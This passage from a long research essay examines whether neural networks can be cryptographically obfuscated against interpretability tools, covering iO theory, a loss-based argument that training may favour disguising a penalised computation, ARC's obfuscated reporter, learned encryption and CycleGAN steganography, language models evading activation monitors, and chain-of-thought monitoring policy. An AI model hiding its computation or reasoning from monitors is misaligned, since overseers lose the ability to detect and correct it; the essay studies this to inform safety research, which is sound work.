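The definition of iO compares only programs that agree on every input. If two networks disagree about a single loan application, the definition allows their obfuscated versions to look completely different. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the usefulness of iO.

The slow obfuscator from the first section is an extreme case. It outputs the alphabetically first circuit with the same size and function as the original, so all programs of a given size that always output 0 become the same string, and any program of that size with a trigger becomes a different one. Anyone who knew the string for the harmless programs could certify that a program is harmless by obfuscating it and comparing the result with that string. The obfuscator would therefore expose every trigger,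 even though it satisfies the definition of iO perfectly.

iO by itself hides how a program works, but not what it does on inputs that nobody has tried. In the proof that no certifier can handle every network, it is the pseudorandom generator that hides the trigger, and such generators exist only if one-way functions do. iO alone is therefore no obstacle to an interpretability researcher who only wants to predict a network's outputs.

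A defender of the worst-case view can reply that an efficient iO hides a secret as well as any other efficient obfuscator could, as the first section explained. Barak and colleagues proved that this also holds for pairs of circuits that behave differently, even if the other obfuscator is very slow. The proof assumes that the reader can run the iO, so it doesn't cover the alphabetical method, which takes too long.

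Barak and colleagues also proposed a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, under which anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which they disagree. A trigger that nobody can find would therefore be undetectable. If such obfuscators exist, every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) is essentially one of them. However, none of this proves that any particular trigger can be hidden, and the worst-case argument still needs one-way functions to show that.

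### An obfuscator that tidies up

Goldwasser and Rothblum note that if P equalled NP, an obfuscator could quickly find and output the smallest circuit for a program's function, choosing the alphabetically first if several tied. This would be a perfect iO, meaning that even a reader with unlimited time couldn't tell which program the output came from.

The output would also be the most compressed version of the program, with no unnecessary gates. A circuit of two-input gates needs at least n − 1 gates to compute the parity of n bits, because it has to take in every bit. If XOR gates are allowed, the smallest circuit has n − 1 gates, each combining two partial results, and a person could easily read it. Smallest circuits for other functions might be harder to follow, since compact code often relies on tricks. But an interpretability researcher would probably welcome a tool that reduced a large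 network to its smallest equivalent.

This shows that a program can be easy to understand even when nobody can tell which program it came from.

Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example of the same kind that doesn't assume P = NP. An ordered binary decision diagram is a flow chart that reads its input bits in a fixed order, each at most once, and branches on their values. For a given order, every function has exactly one smallest diagram, and a fast algorithm can compute it from any other diagram for the function. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest diagram is therefore efficient and perfect. For parity, it returns a diagram with two lanes, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. For a password check, it returns a diagram whose only path to the output 1 follows the bits of the password.

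Goldwasser and Rothblum nevertheless call this obfuscation "best-possible", in a precise sense. An obfuscator O is best-possible if for every efficient learner L there is an efficient simulator S such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ with the same size and function,

L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are computationally indistinguishable.

A reader can learn nothing from the obfuscated program that they could not also learn from any other program that computes the same function and is the same size as the original. Every efficient iO has this property, because the simulator can obfuscate C₂ and run L on the result. The obfuscated password diagram reveals the password only because every diagram for that function does. So the best possible obfuscation of a program may hide very little, and how much it hides depends on the function and on the kind of program allowed.

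Decision diagrams are a very limited kind of program, though, and there is strong evidence that an efficient iO can't reduce every circuit to a standard form. An obfuscator that did, such as the smallest-circuit obfuscator, would be secure even against readers with unlimited time. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that if an efficient iO had this security even for 3-CNF formulas, which are lists of conditions on three variables each, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most theorists think this hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger classes of problems built on top of NP, never collapses.

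A theorem by Komargodski, Moran and colleagues (2014), in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, goes further. It shows that if iO exists and NP problems are hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist too. The main idea fits in a few lines if we assume that the obfuscator never makes an error. Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, and let

f(r) = iO(Z; r),

where r stands for the obfuscator's random choices. The function f is easy to compute. Suppose that somebody could also invert it efficiently, by finding random choices that lead to a given obfuscated version of Z. They could then find out whether any logical formula C is satisfiable. They would pad C and Z to the same size, obfuscate C, and ask the inverter for random choices that turn Z into the same string.

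- If C is unsatisfiable, it always outputs 0, just like Z. The inverter must then succeed about as often as it does on obfuscated versions of Z, since otherwise it would tell the two apart and break iO.
- If C is satisfiable, the inverter always fails. An obfuscated C outputs 1 on some input, and no random choices can turn Z into a program that does that.

By repeating this with fresh random choices, they could solve satisfiability, which is NP-hard. So if satisfiability is hard, nobody can invert f efficiently.

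Real obfuscators may occasionally produce a faulty program, and then a satisfiable C might share an output with Z. Komargodski and colleagues handle this with a more complicated function that obfuscates Z twice. Their full theorem assumes that, for some NP problem, every efficient randomized algorithm fails on at least one instance at all but finitely many input lengths. This is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP differ, but much weaker than assuming directly that one-way functions exist, since a one-way function has to be hard to invert on random inputs.

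The theorem also answers much of the objection about conduct. Apart from the technicality about input lengths, iO can exist without one-way functions only if efficient randomized algorithms solve every NP problem, in which case a certifier could find a trigger by searching for it. So if NP problems are hard in the required sense, iO provides both ingredients of the trigger argument.

### What iO hides and what it leaves visible

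A program obfuscated with iO can reveal more than anyone could learn by running it on inputs of their choice. For some programs, a reader can recover the source code from any program that computes the same function, although nobody could recover it from inputs and outputs alone. Applying iO to such a program leaves its source code recoverable, and no improvement to iO could prevent this, because the obfuscated program must still compute the same function. People often say that iO hides everything about a program except its input-output behaviour, as ARC's 2026 post does, but this is wrong in the sense that most readers will give it.

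The phrase "input-output behaviour" can mean the whole function, including its value on inputs that nobody will ever try, or only what someone can find out in a reasonable time by running the program. The claim is roughly right in the first sense, because an iO-obfuscated program gives an efficient reader no help in telling the original from other programs of the same size and function. But iO isn't guaranteed to hide facts about the function, such as the secret string α, that can't feasibly be found by running the program yet are plain to anyone with the code.

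A short and accurate statement appears in *Endogenous Interpretation*, a 2026 paper on a different kind of code analysis. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) describes best-possible obfuscation as revealing "no more than any equivalent program does". (The full definition adds a condition on the size of the program.)

The difference matters for ARC's problem because how often a network would do something catastrophic is a fact about its function, and iO alone doesn't ensure that such facts stay hidden. To show that iO hides a particular fact, someone has to show that at least one program of suitable size with the same function hides it. The proofs in the previous section do this for planted triggers and for accuracy on new data, each with the help of a further cryptographic tool. The existence of iO doesn't settle whether obfuscation can hide other properties that an interpretability researcher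 might care about, such as whether a network treats two groups of applicants differently.

The best-possible property also has a more hopeful implication. If someone had a method that could reliably read some fact about a function from iO-obfuscated networks, they could read that fact from any network by obfuscating the network first. No design or training procedure could then hide the fact from an efficient reader. Such facts may exist even on the worst-case view, which is only that they don't include everything one needs for safety.

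### How common unreadable networks are

The theorems establish that unreadable networks exist, but not how common they are in practice. In the constructions from the previous section, someone deliberately runs an obfuscator.

Some of ARC's research aims to make progress on typical networks. It rests on the Matching Sampling Principle, a conjecture about estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights. The conjecture is that, for any architecture and any desired precision, some such method does at least as well, on average over networks with random weights, as running the network on randomly chosen inputs. ARC reports an algorithm for simple layered networks that estimates the average output with less computation than sampling. Obfuscation theory doesn't rule out the conjecture, because a rare family of obfuscated networks would hardly affect an average over random weights.

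Trained weights are not random, however, so success on random networks doesn't show that trained ones are readable. ARC acknowledges this gap and hopes to close it by giving the estimator an advice string that describes the particular network's structure, so that a network that looks very unusual among random ones becomes typical of a narrower class. The staff member who wrote the post calls many of the thoughts on this part of the agenda half-baked and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

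Defenders of the worst-case view argue that rarity doesn't matter when somebody chooses the network. The consultancy that sells a network to the bank can run an obfuscator, so the bank isn't protected by the fact that obfuscated networks are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Komargodski and colleagues show something similar for hard problems in general. They assume that NP problems are hard in the worst case, which allows the hard instances to be rare and difficult to find, and use iO to build a function that is hard to invert on random inputs. Anyone with an obfuscator can then generate hard instances on demand.

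An appeal to rarity also weakens the objection based on virtual black-box obfuscation. Vault and Checker, the programs that defeat every obfuscator, are at least as contrived as an obfuscated loan network. Someone who dismisses obfuscated networks because nobody would come across one by accident should dismiss Vault and Checker for the same reason. Without those counterexamples, most natural programs might be obfuscatable even in the virtual black-box sense, which would be much worse for interpretability than iO.

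How reassuring the rarity of obfuscated networks is therefore depends on where the network came from. The obfuscation theorems hardly matter for a network whose weights were drawn at random, but they apply in full if an adversary supplied it. Training by gradient descent differs from both cases because it selects weights that give low error on the training data. The theorems do not settle whether this selection can also produce an obfuscated network.

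## The case that training could make a network hide its own computation

Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the training objective, whether or not the resulting network is readable. Suppose the objective penalises the network whenever an interpreter detects some unwanted computation. Training can lower the penalty by removing the computation, or by changing it into a form that the interpreter misses. Nobody has to intend the concealment, so the argument applies even when the developer is trying to make the network safe.

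### Removing a computation or disguising it

Imagine that the consultancy from the earlier sections is honest. It doesn't want its loan network to work out applicants' ethnicity from their names and addresses, although doing so would improve the network's predictions of who will repay. The consultancy has an interpreter that reads the weights and raises an alarm if it detects this computation. During training, it minimises

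task loss + μ × Pr[alarm],

where μ sets the size of the penalty. Training could end in any of these networks:

- An open network works out ethnicity in a way that the interpreter always detects. If its task loss is a, its total is a + μ.
- A clean network doesn't work out ethnicity, which raises its task loss by r. The interpreter gives a false alarm with probability f, so the total is a + r + μf.
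- A disguised network works out ethnicity in a form that the interpreter detects only with probability p. The disguise uses up some units that could have helped with the task, which raises the task loss by h. The total is a + h + μp.

The disguised network has a lower total than the clean one when

μ(p − f) < r − h.

Suppose removing the computation raises the loss by r = 0.05 and disguising it raises the loss by h = 0.01, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If the interpreter raises an alarm with probability p = 0.03 for the disguised network and f = 0.01 for the clean one, a penalty of μ = 1 makes the left-hand side 0.02, and the disguised network has the lower total loss. With μ = 3, the left-hand side is 0.06, and the clean network has the lower total loss. But if the interpreter can't tell the two apart, p = f and the penalty drops out of the comparison. Raising μ then makes the open network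 worse but doesn't favor the clean network over the disguised one.

So the outcome depends on how much the task needs the computation, how much the disguise costs, and how often the interpreter sees through it. A disguise is likely to be cheap if the interpreter looks for the computation in one particular form, because many other forms may do the same job. (The comparison is between finished networks, and it leaves open whether gradient descent could find the disguised one.)

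The developer could instead have the interpreter raise an alarm at anything it cannot explain. A network that was merely opaque would then incur the full penalty. This works only if the interpreter can explain nearly everything that clean networks do. Otherwise f rises along with p, and training again favours neither clean nor disguised networks, or even penalises useful computation that is hard to explain.

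### The obfuscated reporter

A version of this argument came out of ARC's work on extracting information from a network's internal state. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. If those actions include tampering with the camera, the predicted video may show a diamond that is no longer there. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

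Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's own information about the diamond into an answer. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and answers with that. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases. If the developers add a penalty meant to exclude the human simulator, training will favour whichever reporter incurs less of it.

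Christiano and colleagues go through several such penalties and look for a way around each. For example, the human simulator needs only the video from the predictor, so it would work equally well with many other predictors. The developers could penalise a reporter for that. But a human simulator could first check that it is attached to the expected predictor, and give nonsense answers if it isn't. It would then work with only one predictor and avoid the penalty, while still answering questions as before. If the predictor has a short description, the check adds little to the reporter's size.

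In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. One group of proposals was to recognise the human simulator by its contents. A reporter that simulates people has to contain a model of how people think, so its activations should help another network predict human behaviour, or a small change to its weights should make it a good predictor itself. The developers could penalise reporters that were useful in this way.

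The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a "deliberately obfuscated human simulator" as a counterexample. It gives the same answers as the ordinary human simulator, but its code is so tangled that nobody can easily adapt it to another task. Obfuscation makes the simulator larger, but it may still be smaller than the direct translator. Suppose the ordinary simulator has size S, the translator has size T, and obfuscation multiplies a program's size by c. The obfuscated simulator is smaller than the translator if cS < T. The ordinary simulator's size depends on how humans think, which is fixed, but the translator may have to grow with the predictor. For any fixed c, the inequality could therefore hold once the predictor is large enough.

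ARC gives indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as the extreme case and says this would make the reporter useless for essentially anything except being run. iO doesn't guarantee that much, but ARC also points out that simpler kinds of obfuscation would defeat each proposal in this group, so the counterexample doesn't depend on iO.

The counterexample is evidence that a training strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but only weak evidence about what training does in practice. In ARC's method, one side proposes a training strategy and the other wins by describing any consistent situation, however unlikely, in which the strategy would fail. An obfuscated reporter meets that standard. The counterexample does fit the common intuition that people, who already struggle to understand large weight matrices, would presumably struggle more if training had optimised the matrices to be incomprehensible.

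### Hiding from one interpreter, from a class, and from all of them

Claims that a network can hide its computation vary enormously in strength, depending on whom it hides from.

- Hiding from one fixed interpreter means evading an interpreter that the developer chose in advance. Another interpreter might expose the computation immediately.
- Hiding from a class of interpreters means evading the best member of the class, including one that somebody trains after the network is finished. The class might be all linear probes, which are formulas that take a weighted sum of a network's activations (the numbers its units output) and compare it with a threshold. It might also be all networks of a certain design and training budget.
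- Hiding from every efficient interpreter means that, for any polynomial-time algorithm, the difference between p and f is negligible.

Hiding is cryptographic only if it works against every efficient interpreter. Obfuscation theory shows how someone could hide a network's mechanism this way, provided that some permitted network has the same size and computes the same function as the forbidden one. The clean loan network from the example does not meet this condition. It predicts repayment less accurately than the disguised network, so anyone with enough data could tell the two apart without reading any weights. But accuracy alone doesn't prove that a network uses ethnicity, and an interpreter that flagged accurate networks would also reject the permitted one.

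An experiment can show that a network evades a particular interpreter, and testing many interpreters can support the claim that it evades a class of them. But experiments can't establish that a network evades every efficient interpreter, because there will always be algorithms nobody has tried. Establishing that would take a proof like those in the earlier sections.

The selection argument also gets weaker as the claim gets stronger. If the consultancy trains against a single interpreter, the penalty stops favouring better disguises once that interpreter flags the network no more often than it would a clean one. Retraining the interpreter whenever the network evades it would keep up the pressure, but only to evade the kinds of interpreter that the consultancy can train, because the objective doesn't reward a network for resisting algorithms that were never run on it.

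### Why encrypted activations are not enough

A network might be able to hide a computation by encrypting the result. Suppose an early layer of the loan network computes a bit v, which is 1 for applicants from a certain ethnic group, and a much later layer uses v in the decision. The layers in between could carry v in encrypted form.

The simplest method, flipping v whenever a fixed key bit is 1, hides nothing from someone who has examples. The activation is then always equal to v or always the opposite of v, and a linear probe would find either pattern at once. The disguise has to vary from one application to the next. A pseudorandom function F_k does this. It is a function with a secret key k whose outputs look random to any efficient reader who doesn't have the key, and cryptographers can build one from any one-way function. The network could compute a string t from the application, one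 that almost never repeats, and pass on the pair

(t, v ⊕ F_k(t)),

where ⊕ is XOR. Without k, the second item tells an efficient reader nothing about v. A monitor that looks only at these activations would fail.

But someone who reads the weights is in a much better position. For v to affect the decision, a later layer has to compute F_k(t) and undo the XOR, so that layer's weights contain k. The reader can also run the network and check each unit in turn to find the one where v reappears, without identifying the key or the cipher.

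Public-key encryption doesn't solve this problem, because the decrypting layers would still need the private key even though the encrypting layers would hold only the public one. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would let the network keep its intermediate results encrypted almost to the end. But the bank needs a readable decision, so the last layers would need the key to decrypt it, and that key would also decrypt the intermediate results.

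Hiding an encrypted value v from someone who can read the weights would require obfuscating the whole block of layers that decrypts and uses v, so that neither v nor the key ever appears in plain form. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) alone is not guaranteed to hide the key. Even if the block were perfectly obfuscated, a reader could still run it on encrypted values of their choice and observe the results. If the decision always changed with v, those results would be enough to reveal v.

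### Whether another network could read what the later layers read

Sceptics of the selection argument argue more generally that activations affect the output only if later layers can use them, and that training adjusts the early and late layers together so that they can. If one trained network can use the information, another should be able to learn to do the same. On this view, an interpreter trained by gradient descent will be able to read any code that gradient descent produces.

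The sceptics are right about encrypted activations, because a copy of the later layers can decrypt them. Obfuscation is different because layers that use information need not output it. If a bank copies the later layers of an obfuscated loan network, it can turn activations into a decision, but it could already do that by running the network. The copy doesn't show how the decision was reached. Similarly, every gate in an obfuscated parity circuit can use its inputs, yet no efficient reader can tell whether the circuit began as a chain or a tree.

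ARC's counterexample also holds if an interpreter could eventually decode the obfuscated reporter. The proposals work only if decoding it is easier than training a predictor of human behaviour from scratch. ARC argues that decoding could be much harder, in which case nothing in the reporter's weights would show that it contains a model of people.

The sceptics' point therefore holds for codes that are only unfamiliar, not for obfuscated ones. Two experiments from the 2010s give some idea of the codes gradient descent finds when an objective rewards secrecy or makes it useful.

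### Networks that learned to encrypt

In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three networks, called Alice, Bob and Eve, without giving them an encryption algorithm. Alice received a random N-bit message and a random N-bit key, and output N numbers as the ciphertext. Bob tried to reconstruct the message from the ciphertext and the key, while Eve tried to reconstruct it from the ciphertext alone.

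Eve's training minimised the number of message bits it got wrong. Alice and Bob's joint training minimised Bob's error plus

(N/2 − Eve's error)² / (N/2)².

For N = 16, this second term is zero when Eve gets 8 bits wrong, as expected from guessing. It is 1 when Eve gets every bit right or every bit wrong, because Eve could recover the message from all-wrong answers by flipping them. Training alternated between one batch of examples for Alice and Bob and two for Eve.

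In one successful run, Bob's and Eve's errors fell together at first. After about 10,000 steps, Alice and Bob changed to a code that Eve could not decode, and by about 15,000 steps Bob was reading the messages almost perfectly while Eve did little better than guessing.

Abadi and Andersen then tested whether Alice and Bob's messages would stay secret from a new Eve. Of 20 runs with 16-bit messages, 6 had failed during training. For each of the other 14, they kept Alice and Bob fixed and trained Eve from scratch five times. The best new Eve in each run got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, averaging 6.1. If success means that Bob made almost no errors and the best new Eve got at least 6 bits wrong, half of the 20 runs succeeded.

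This is some evidence that a network can learn to hide information from one class of interpreters, networks of Eve's design with a limited training budget. The hiding is weak by cryptographic standards. Alice could have XORed each message bit with a key bit, and because every message came with a fresh key, Eve could then have done no better than get 8 bits wrong on average. Training found a more complicated and less secure scheme. Abadi and Andersen say that their approach gives much weaker guarantees than classical cryptography because it considers one or a few trained adversaries rather than all possible ones.

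Eve also lacked the key, an input that only Alice and Bob received. A single network has no such private input, so someone reading its weights is in the position of an Eve that has the key and a copy of Bob.

A variant with public keys comes closer to that situation, because Eve received everything Alice used to encrypt and only Bob had the secret key. In most runs, a retrained Eve could read the messages nearly as well as Bob, but in one run, five retrained Eves all failed. The sceptics would expect the usual result, although the networks were also too simple to learn the arithmetic that real public-key encryption relies on.

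In another experiment, the networks had to learn what to hide. Alice received three correlated numbers, A, B and C, and had to publish an estimate of a fourth, D, without revealing anything about C. It also sent a ciphertext to help Bob estimate D more accurately. At first Eve could guess C better than a network given only C's distribution, but this advantage fell to zero. The published estimate was slightly less accurate than Bob's, so the trained system had left some information about C out of the published number and kept it in the ciphertext. The loan example treats removing information and hiding it as alternative responses to a penalty, but this system did both.

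### A photograph hidden in a map

Abadi and Andersen rewarded secrecy directly, but Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found hidden information in a system whose designers had not asked for any. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminator networks learn to tell generated images from real ones. Training penalizes F and G when the discriminators succeed and, separately, when translating an image there and back doesn't reproduce the original.

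Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so F can't put all of a photograph's content into the map's visible features, as the designers had hoped it would. A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. Yet when Chu and colleagues trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, it reproduced such details almost perfectly. In one case it reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey on the intermediate map.

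The map did contain the details, as tiny variations from pixel to pixel, which Chu and colleagues made visible by increasing the local contrast. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, too little for a person to see, damaged the reconstructed photograph nearly as much as any noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had much less effect, so the information was mostly in the fine grain and not in what a person would recognise as the map.

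The code also had some structure. The researchers made two copies of a photograph of a field, each with a tree added in a different spot, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the map of the unedited photograph, G produced a field with both trees.

Training G contributed to this code. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues compare this with an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny change to an input to force a particular output, except that here the attacked network was being trained to produce that output.

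The discriminator played the role that the interpreter has in the selection argument. Dropping the roof details would have satisfied the discriminator but made the reconstruction worse, while hiding them satisfied both parts of the objective. *StegoGAN* (2024), a later image-translation method, starts from the same finding and links the hidden signal to classes of object that appear in one kind of image and have no match in the other. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the result as a loophole in the training objective.

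Neither the discriminator nor the human eye detected the hidden data, but standard image processing exposed it, and anyone with a copy of G could decode it. The technique also concealed only data in an image, not the mechanism of F or G.

### Monitors and written reasoning

In later experiments on language models, *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations, including monitors absent from training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that some kinds of monitor still work when models are trained to evade them. A model that evades unseen monitors is hiding from part of a class of interpreters, not just from one fixed interpreter. None of these results covers every efficient interpreter or suggests that the models' weights are obfuscated in the cryptographic sense.

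A developer can avoid pressuring a network to hide its computation by keeping the interpreter out of the training objective and using it only to check the result. OpenAI applies this policy to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Monitors read that text for signs of misconduct, and a model penalised for incriminating reasoning during training might learn to leave it out without behaving any better. OpenAI's 2026 *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* states that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitors remain useful.

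The same analysis disclosed lapses in the policy. Automated graders, which are language models whose scores feed into the reward, had seen the chain of thought during part of the training of some released models. OpenAI corrected this and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in an outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Because the exposure was limited and accidental, the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer deliberately penalised suspicious reasoning throughout training.

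## The case that gradient descent does not produce cryptographic obfuscation

Even if a training objective favours an obfuscated network, gradient descent may never find it, because it starts from random weights and moves in small steps. Sceptics of the selection argument doubt that this process ever produces cryptographic obfuscation. Cryptographic functions provide almost no useful gradient and depend on exact arithmetic, and known obfuscators produce enormous programs. A partly obfuscated network also seems to have no advantage over a plain one.

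### A signal too small to follow

A parity function labels each n-bit input by whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. There are 2^n such functions, one for each subset. Slightly more than n labelled examples are usually enough to find the subset by solving linear equations. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) explains why gradient descent has far more trouble finding it.

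Write the labels as +1 and −1. Any two different parities h and h′ agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of h(x)h′(x) over all inputs is zero. Let p_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w, and suppose that training minimises the squared error

F_h(w) = E[½(p_w(x) − h(x))²],

where E is the average over inputs. The gradient is then

∇F_h(w) = E[p_w(x)∇p_w(x)] − E[h(x)∇p_w(x)].

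Only the second term depends on the target. For a single weight, it is the correlation between h and a function g(x), which measures how much the output on x changes when that weight moves. The parities are uncorrelated with one another, so g can't correlate strongly with many of them. In fact, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parities add up to at most E[g(x)²]. (This is Bessel's inequality, a relative of Pythagoras's theorem.) Adding up over all the weights, and writing G² for an upper bound on the average squared length of ∇p_w(x), gives

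Σ_h ‖E[h(x)∇p_w(x)]‖² ≤ G².

The sum has 2^n terms, so their average is at most G²/2^n. The variance of the gradient over a random choice of target is no larger than this average, and therefore

Var ≤ G²/2^n.

This holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights. Since variance is a squared quantity, changing the target typically changes the gradient by at most about G/2^(n/2).

For n = 100, the variance is at most about 7.9 × 10^(−31) times G², so the typical change in the gradient is at most about 8.9 × 10^(−16) times G. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding error would usually be larger than this change. Sampling is a bigger problem, because a gradient estimated from B random examples is off by roughly G/√B. Reducing that error to the size of the change would take about 2^100 examples, or 10^30.

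In practice, training fails much earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, which is wide enough to represent any parity. At around n = 30, it still did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. The difficulty comes from the random choice of subset. They note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all n bits, which is a single function known in advance.

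If the secret subset has only k members, there are far fewer possible targets. For n = 100 and k = 3 there are 161,700, and the same argument allows the target to change the gradient by about G/402. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested these sparse parities with n up to 30 and k up to 4, on networks ranging from a single unusual unit to small transformers. For each combination of settings, they found a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs solved the problem within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, close to the theoretical limit for algorithms that learn only from noisy averages over the data.

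In most of these runs the error barely moved for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the gradient was slightly larger for the relevant bits all along, and that training gradually amplified the difference. The timing also doesn't fit a random search, which is most likely to succeed at the very start, because they saw no such early successes in a million runs.

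Gradient descent can exploit a weak signal if it is consistent, but a pseudorandom function is designed to have no such signal. A training procedure that learned from examples to predict the function's value on new inputs would distinguish it from a random function, which no efficient procedure can do. Consistent with this, the cryptographer Adi Shamir reports in a talk called *Deep Neural Cryptography* that several attempts to train networks on input-output pairs from AES, the most widely used encryption standard, have all failed. The networks memorise the examples but cannot encrypt new inputs.

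### Starting weights that act as a computer

The bound on the gradient's variance does not prove that ordinary training can't learn parities. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The gradient for a single example is (p_w(x) − h(x))∇p_w(x), which depends on the label h(x). Averaging over many examples loses this information, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can update the weights after each example. A network that stored enough labels could find the parity by solving linear equations.

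*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) turns this idea into a general theorem. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then SGD with one example per step can train a polynomial-size network to almost the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The theorem covers random parities and tolerates some noise in the gradients. It requires special initial weights, which an efficient procedure can construct without knowing the target function. These weights in effect make the network a computer, and the SGD updates run the learning algorithm on it.

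The result fails if training uses the full gradient or sufficiently large batches. Abbe and Sandon prove that the error rate is then at least

½ − (J/σ)(1/m + c)^(1/4).

Here m is the batch size, σ is the amount of gradient noise, and J is the total size of the gradient steps when the labels are random. The number c is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which is 2^(−n) for random parities. For n = 100 and a very large batch, the last factor is about 3 × 10^(−8), so the error stays near one half unless J/σ is in the tens of millions. For m = 1, the last factor is at least 1, and the bound rules out very little.

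The theorem doesn't make pseudorandom functions learnable, because no efficient algorithm can learn one. It does show that gradient descent can carry out a cryptographic computation from at least one starting point. The emulated algorithm could even include an obfuscator, but the theorem guarantees only the network's accuracy, not what a reader would find in the trained weights.

Nobody trains networks from such starting points, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to. They conjecture that training from ordinary random weights fails on any function that has almost no correlation with the output of a random network. If they are right, the sceptics' conclusion holds for training in practice.

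### Exact arithmetic in a network of real numbers

Ciphers work on bits, and changing one input bit scrambles the entire output, whereas networks work on real numbers and usually tolerate small errors. One might therefore expect cryptography inside a network to be too fragile to work.

In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) built AES out of ReLU units by hand and asked whether it stays secure against an attacker who can submit any real numbers in place of bits. The attacker sees the outputs but cannot see or control the key. The work first circulated in early 2025, when the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised it in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*.

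The obvious construction is easy to break. AES begins by combining each input bit x with a key bit k using XOR, which a network can compute as

XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x).

This is correct when x and k are bits. If x is slightly above or below 0, however, the result gives away the key.

| Key bit k | Result for x = −0.1 | Result for x = 0 | Result for x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
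| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the key bit is 0, the inputs −0.1 and 0.1 lead to the same intermediate result and therefore the same final output. If it is 1, the final outputs usually differ. Two queries per bit are enough to recover a 128-bit key. Gerault and colleagues tested their attack on full AES-128, and it succeeded every time.

Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem. After the XOR, AES passes each group of eight bits through a fixed table called an S-box. In the hand-built network, moving the inputs slightly changes an S-box output of 1 but leaves an output of 0 unchanged. All eight outputs stay the same only when they are all 0, which happens for exactly one S-box input, 01010010. An attacker can therefore try different bytes until small changes no longer affect the ciphertext, and then work out eight bits of the key. Shamir reports that this attack,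 too, always worked.

The repair that Gerault and colleagues propose uses a steeper step function,

STEP(x) = 3(ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔)),

which is 0 below ⅓ and 1 above ⅔. Other units force the output to zero whenever any input falls between those values. They prove that an attacker then learns nothing from real-valued inputs that bits would not have revealed. The protection adds a constant number of layers, and a number of units proportional to the number of inputs and outputs.

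The proof assumes exact real numbers, which computers don't have. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (September 2026), Kim and Lee recovered the key of the protected AES-128 with 128 queries, using an input that the protection fails to round to a bit. Very large inputs can cause such failures. Near 3,000,000, single precision stores numbers only to the nearest quarter, so the two ReLU terms in STEP differ by 0.5 instead of ⅓, and the result is 1.5 instead of 1. Higher precision doesn't remove the weakness, since Kim and Lee found suitable inputs in all four number formats they tried. Limiting the inputs before the rounding step blocks their attack, but nobody has proved that the whole construction is secure in finite precision.

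These results don't rule out cryptography in a network. A very careful designer can put it there with little overhead, and experts fix the flaws as they find them. But the features that make it reliable also make it hard to train. STEP absorbs small errors because it is flat almost everywhere, and its gradient is zero wherever it is flat. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same problem in networks whose units have flat regions, and needed a different update rule to train them efficiently. Training could begin with gentle slopes and steepen them later, so the flat regions make training harder but don't prove it impossible.

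The work also addresses a weaker kind of secrecy than obfuscation, since someone who could read the key in the network's weights wouldn't need these attacks.

### The price of hiding everything

In the loan example, training favors the disguised network only if the disguise takes few enough resources. If hiding something requires indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), then on current evidence it takes far too many.

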